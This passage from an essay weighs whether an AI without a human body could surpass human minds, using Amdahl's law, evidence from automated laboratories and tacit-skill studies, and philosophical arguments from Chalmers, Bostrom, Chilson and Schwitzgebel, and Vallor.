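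A simple formula shows how much waiting matters. Suppose physical work takes up a share p of the time a research project needs, and a machine does the rest, the thinking, k times faster than people do. Then

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If half of a project's time is physical and the other half is sped up by a factor of k = 100, the whole project goes about 2 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.005)).

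| Physical share of the time | Speed-up with thinking 100 times faster | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 100 |

When physical work takes half the time, thinking infinitely fast is hardly better than thinking 100 times faster. For a 100-fold speedup in thinking to produce Amodei's tenfold gain, physical work could take only about 9% of the time. That looks low for a science in which mice take weeks to breed and drug trials take years. His forecast therefore depends on machines changing how biologists do research, which he expects.

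Yudkowsky guessed that AI research, where experiments run on computers, might speed up by a factor of only 50 if its researchers thought 1,000 times faster. By the formula, that would mean about 2% of research time now goes on things that wouldn't speed up. The true share is probably higher, since large training runs last for months. But Yudkowsky assumed that the faster researchers would switch to smaller experiments, whereas the formula assumes that everyone keeps working in the same way.

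This is the assumption most likely to fail. A better researcher may need fewer experiments. If good choices cut the physical work to a fifth, a project that was half physical would go 1/(0.1 + 0.005), or about 9.5, times faster instead of 2. Simulation can also replace some of the work. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of many proteins within minutes, whereas determining one in a laboratory could take months or years. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that people had worked out by experiment over half a century, which gives Kelly's argument some support.

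Running many experiments at once is another way round the limit. With a hundred benches, a hundred one-day tests take one day. This doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and no number of benches will show within a month what a drug does after ten years. The formula can also be too optimistic. If ideas become easier to produce, more experiments may have to wait for the same few microscopes, and the physical share of the time will grow.

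None of this supports the ceiling claim, because human scientists have to wait for the same mouse experiments. A machine that did research only twice as fast as humans would finish twenty years of human research in ten. Kelly's argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure ageing within days, but not that it would do so before us.

### Hands in the laboratory

Laboratory work also depends on skill, which Polanyi thought nobody could learn from textbooks alone. The sociologist Harry Collins found good evidence of this in the early 1970s, when he studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded using only published papers. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

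A machine without hands might get round this by telling people what to do. Researchers tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in 2026. Novices attempted a series of standard biology laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 language models and the others with only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not significant, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

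The result fits Polanyi's view that advice in words is a poor substitute for practice. It is weaker evidence about what a machine could achieve, because a machine with a research budget could employ trained technicians, as professors do, instead of relying on novices. Nobody has published such a trial with the models of 2026, which are considerably better.

Another option is to automate most of the manual work. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories, reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's equipment to find cheaper mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. The model proposed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. No person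 could have tested that many by hand in that time. But the companies were reporting on their own products, people still had to prepare and load materials, and the problem suited robots well because it consisted of mixing small amounts of liquid and reading off a number.

Automated laboratories can also misjudge their results. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, using recipes chosen by software. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists reviewed the data and argued that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials, partly because the software had misread its X-ray measurements. An experienced chemist would have been more suspicious, but the mistake was in interpreting a graph, and a chemist doesn't need her body to do that once the graph is on the screen.

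### Advantages that don't depend on a body

The case for machine superiority begins with hardware. In his 2014 book, Bostrom pointed out that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor performs about two billion steps. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. These figures describe individual parts, and a brain makes up for slow parts by using billions of them at once. But the differences are large enough that a machine could still think much faster than we do.

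Software is also easy to copy, along with everything it has learned, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If a thousand copies each read ten times as fast as a person, together they could read as much in a day as one person could in 27 years. The copies might also work together better than people can. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against thousands of people who discussed and voted on each move. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently when they can share ideas only by talking.

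Copying does not add abilities that the original lacks. A thousand copies of a clumsy nurse are no better at finding a vein than the original. Copies also share the same faults, so anyone who discovers how to trap one copy of a Go program can trap all of them.

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), Chalmers argued for superintelligence. If people ever build a machine as intelligent as they are, he reasoned, they will probably use a method they can extend, for example by adding computing power or improving the training. Extending it would produce a machine more intelligent than any person. Since designing machines takes intelligence, that machine could design a better one, and so on.

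Chalmers allowed that the process might stop because people choose not to continue or because the gains shrink. For example, if the first machine designs one that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% better than the first. Even that would be enough to surpass people, if only slightly.

The argument assumes a machine that has already equalled humans, so it doesn't work against Fjelland or Landgrebe and Smith, who think that no machine will. It is more effective against someone who accepts that machines may match humans but insists that they can't surpass them. That person has to explain why the limit falls exactly at the level of human ability, and the need for a body doesn't explain it. If a machine needed a body to match humans, engineers could go further by giving it better senses, more hands or several bodies at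 once.

A machine with no body of its own would still have access to the world. Nobody can feel a gravitational wave. Physicists study them through numbers on a screen, which a program can read as well as they can. A machine can also direct robots and give instructions to people. One might object that people's bodies then do part of the work, and at present they usually do. But physicists rely on welders and electricians too, and we don't say that a physicist who can't weld is limited by her body. A machine may depend on people for a long time, but it could be far better than them at physics throughout that time.

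### Superhuman by what measure

The claim that a machine without a human body cannot surpass human minds assumes that we can tell when one mind is ahead of another overall. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, doubt that minds can be ranked this way. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, and argue that no neutral method can combine so many abilities into one number. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and liable to make mistakes that hardly any person would make, even in the areas where it is strongest.

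Whether a machine surpasses a person overall can depend on how much each ability counts, and there is no single right weighting. Suppose, using invented scores, that a person scores 50 for reasoning and 50 for handling objects, while a machine scores 90 and 20. If both abilities count equally, the machine wins by 55 to 50. If handling objects counts for 70% of the total, the person wins by 50 to 41.

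Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the idea of general intelligence by comparing it to strength. Arm and leg muscles are different, but calling somebody strong is still useful, because health, age, hormones and training affect all the muscles together. The comparison works well for people, whose abilities also tend to rise and fall together, but less well for machines. A person who does very well on an IQ test can probably also learn to drive, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we can't draw such conclusions from a language model's score.

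On their view, we can't infer from a model's failure at an easy task that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, or from its proof of a theorem that it will be good at politics. But this doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible. If a machine scored 90 for both reasoning and handling objects, it would beat the person under any weighting. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes a case of this kind. Without a neutral scale, we can't say exactly when a machine has overtaken us, but we can say that a machine that is ahead in every ability has done so.

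A participant in the Leiter Reports discussion objects that comparing language models with people is unfair, since a person with as much memory and computing power might do just as well. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its speed against a bird's, and declaring that we have achieved flight. The difference in resources matters if we want to know whose method is more impressive, but it doesn't matter to a patient whether the program that found the right treatment used more electricity than a doctor would have.

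In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. "Aren't we more than that?" she asked. She fears that people who compare themselves with machines on such tasks will come to value only what those tasks measure.

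On her view, a machine might outperform people at every task anyone could devise and still not be more than human, because being human isn't a matter of performing tasks. She and Bostrom can both be right, since his definition concerns only achievement.

They come closest to disagreeing over abilities that partly depend on performance, such as empathy. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions that people had posted online and had health professionals compare a doctor's reply to each with one from ChatGPT, without telling them which was which. The professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of those from the doctors, who were busy and answering strangers for free. But the raters were judging how the replies read, and nobody took the result as evidence that ChatGPT felt sympathy. Patients who only want a kind and clear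 answer may be better off with the program, but those who want somebody to care about them would not get that from it.
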